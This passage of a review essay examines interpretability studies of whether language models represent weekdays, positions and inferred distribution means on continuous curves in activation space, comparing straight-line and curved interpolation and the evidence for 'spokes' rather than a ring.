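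Their direct evidence that real activations are curved is harder to interpret. They learn a compressed version of activation space and divide the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance, often getting ratios well above 1. But as they define the ratio, the first distance is in the units of the original space and the second is in the units of the compressed space, so a flat surface that is twice as large in the original space would also have a ratio of 2.

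### When every position is real

Unlike weekdays, a car's position varies continuously. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to escape from a valley, then interpolated between the network's states for two positions. Along a straight path, the car in the decoded pictures was blurred or its position was ambiguous, and then it jumped to its destination. Along the fitted curve, it moved smoothly up the hill.

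The pictures are the best evidence here because they come from the network's own decoder. They show that a straight mixture of two positions isn't a position in between. The study also reports probabilities for the car's position, but it calculates them from the distances between the activation and the averages for each position, so they are bound to favour a path that stays close to those averages.

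### Halfway from 300 to 700

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues tested an ordered concept that the model has to infer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. For example, when the mean was 300 and the standard deviation was 100, the probabilities were centered around 300, and about two-thirds of the total fell between 200 and 400.

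The activations for means from 300 to 700 lie along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues moved the last layer's activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the prediction was much more spread out than for a real list with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. Moving along the fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. As with the weekdays, that success was partly guaranteed, because the real lists used to fit the curve included some with a mean of 500.

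A wide prediction centred on 500 could mean several things, and they differ in shape.

| Meaning of the midpoint | Shape of the prediction | Standard deviation | Probability of exactly 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is 500 | One peak at 500 | 100 | 0.40% |
| The mean is either 300 or 700 | Peaks at 300 and 700 | 224 | 0.05% |
| The mean could be anywhere from 300 to 700 | One broad hump | 153 | 0.24% |

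The first row is the intermediate value that the order implies. The second is an even blend of the two original predictions, which is also the right forecast for someone who can't tell which of the two means is correct. So in this task, unlike in the apple example, blending and uncertainty give the same prediction. A large variance rules out the first row, but the probability of 500 is needed to distinguish between the others.

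The prediction could also be wide without the model representing uncertainty at all. After the last layer, only normalisation and the linear conversion to logits remain. Leave out normalisation for a moment, and the midpoint's logits are the average of the two sets of logits. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the logit of a number x is −(x − mean)²/20,000, plus a constant. Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives

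−½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²]/20,000 = −(x − 500)²/20,000 + constant.

This is exactly the normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. If the model's predictions were perfectly normal, a straight mixture would give the right answer with the right spread. Normalisation wouldn't widen the prediction either, because restoring the midpoint's length makes the logits more extreme and the prediction narrower.

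The extra width must then arise because the model's logits depart from the ideal curve, perhaps in the tails. Under a normal distribution with a mean of 300, the logit of 700 is 8 below the peak. If the model's logit were only 4 below, and likewise for 300 when the mean is 700, then 300, 500 and 700 would all be equally likely at the midpoint. Such an error has only a modest effect on ordinary predictions, because the model usually gives such distant numbers little probability, but in a mixture it counts as much as an error near the peak.

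Wide predictions also occur on real inputs. When Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700, the predicted mean moved quickly to its new value, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A mixed state that predicts 500 with a wide spread might resemble the model's state just after such a switch, or its state on a steady list with a mean of 500 and a large standard deviation. Comparing the mixed activation with both would show whether it matches either.

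### Steps around the ring

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question whether the curve between two weekdays has any meaning within the model. They fitted the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, but inserted the changed activation after layer 2 instead of layer 28. The prompts were sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation at the day's name and measured the effect at the full stop.

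At layer 2, moving around the ring at a constant speed changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, as the plateaus do in GPT-2 Large. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28, the output changed more smoothly. They conclude that the smooth transitions in the earlier study came from intervening so close to the output, where changes in the activation carry over fairly directly to the logits.

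That is a serious qualification, but the two experiments also change different variables. In a question like "What day is two days after Monday?", the activation at the word "Monday" in layer 2 represents the day named in the question, while the activation at the last token in layer 28 represents the answer. Gupta and colleagues show this on the arithmetic questions. Changing the activation at the named day gave the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Changing the activation at the last token had no effect until layer 18 and succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31. A model could round the named day before doing arithmetic with it and still give graded probabilities for the answer.

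As with redness, a threshold in later layers could produce these steps even if layer 2 stores a continuous quantity. Testing whether the stored ring is continuous requires looking for real inputs that produce the states in between.

### Spokes instead of a ring

Gupta and colleagues also steered off the ring, from its centre out to 1.6 times its radius. At each of 56 positions around the circle and 17 distances from the centre, they measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affected the state at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest in the direction of each day, and these low regions extended past the ring like spokes. So the pattern depends mainly on which day a state points towards and isn't specific to the ring's radius.

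The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the small change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
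| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Llama and Mistral are several times more sensitive to movement along the ring at points between days than at the days themselves, as one would expect at a boundary between two plateaus. The difference is small for movement in other directions, and it disappears in GPT-2 XL. The evidence therefore supports the spokes well in two of the three models, mostly as a pattern in how those models respond to movement from one day towards the next.

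Gupta and colleagues tested whether the boundaries exist only because the vocabulary has seven separate words for the days. When they removed the day names from the output before measuring how it changed, the effect became smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

On an ideal circle, the straight-line midpoint of Monday and Wednesday lies on Tuesday's spoke, at 62% of the ring's radius. If only the position in the circle matters, inserting this midpoint at layer 2 should make the model treat the day as Tuesday, though this is untested. The model could still favor Monday and Wednesday over Tuesday if each day's own direction matters as well.

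### Looking for real states between the days

Late Monday might lie between Monday and Tuesday. Joshua Engels and colleagues found earlier that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation slightly towards the day before, and evening phrases shift it towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in sentences that gave the time and the day. But the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

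They then tested whether the shifts affect the predicted time of day. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also made an equally large change in the direction that separates late from early, after removing its component along the ring. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model stores the time of day at that word almost entirely outside the ring.

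Sentences that express uncertainty between two days allow a more direct comparison with interpolation. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 such sentences, including "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varied how strongly they favoured each day, and recorded the activation at the full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring but kept pointing towards one of the two named days.

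For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43. An even mixture of two confident activations at 0.56 would lie at about 0.35 and point towards the day in between. The activation for real uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday therefore doesn't lie halfway between the activations for the two days, at least at this position in the sentence. The result is less clear for neighbouring days, whose groups of activations overlap. The distance of 0.56 also shows that the ring is weaker at the full stop than at the day's name.

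Wurgaft and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped weekday questions by the size of the number to add, since larger numbers make the model less certain. The average activations formed a stack of rings, roughly like a curved cylinder. Moving around any of the first three rings took the answer through the weekdays in order, and answers were less certain on the rings for larger numbers. In both studies, then, uncertainty varies along a direction that leaves the day unchanged.

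Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for activations that fell between the days in 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a day's name. The activations for each day were widely scattered. They were typically 0.65 ring radii from their centre, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text. When they replaced the final day with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation across the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven separate groups.

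This is good evidence that context doesn't turn one day into something between two days. But every excerpt ended in one of seven words, and the measurement was at that word. Expressions such as "midweek" or "the weekend" might produce states between the groups, and this search couldn't have found them.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural states, and that a concept with only seven values may be especially likely to look discrete. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. Ages would be a useful next case, because text mentions almost every whole number of years. If the steps at layer 2 come from the values in a model's training text, they should be one year wide. Wider steps, such as one per decade, would mean that the later layers merge ages that appear separately in that text.
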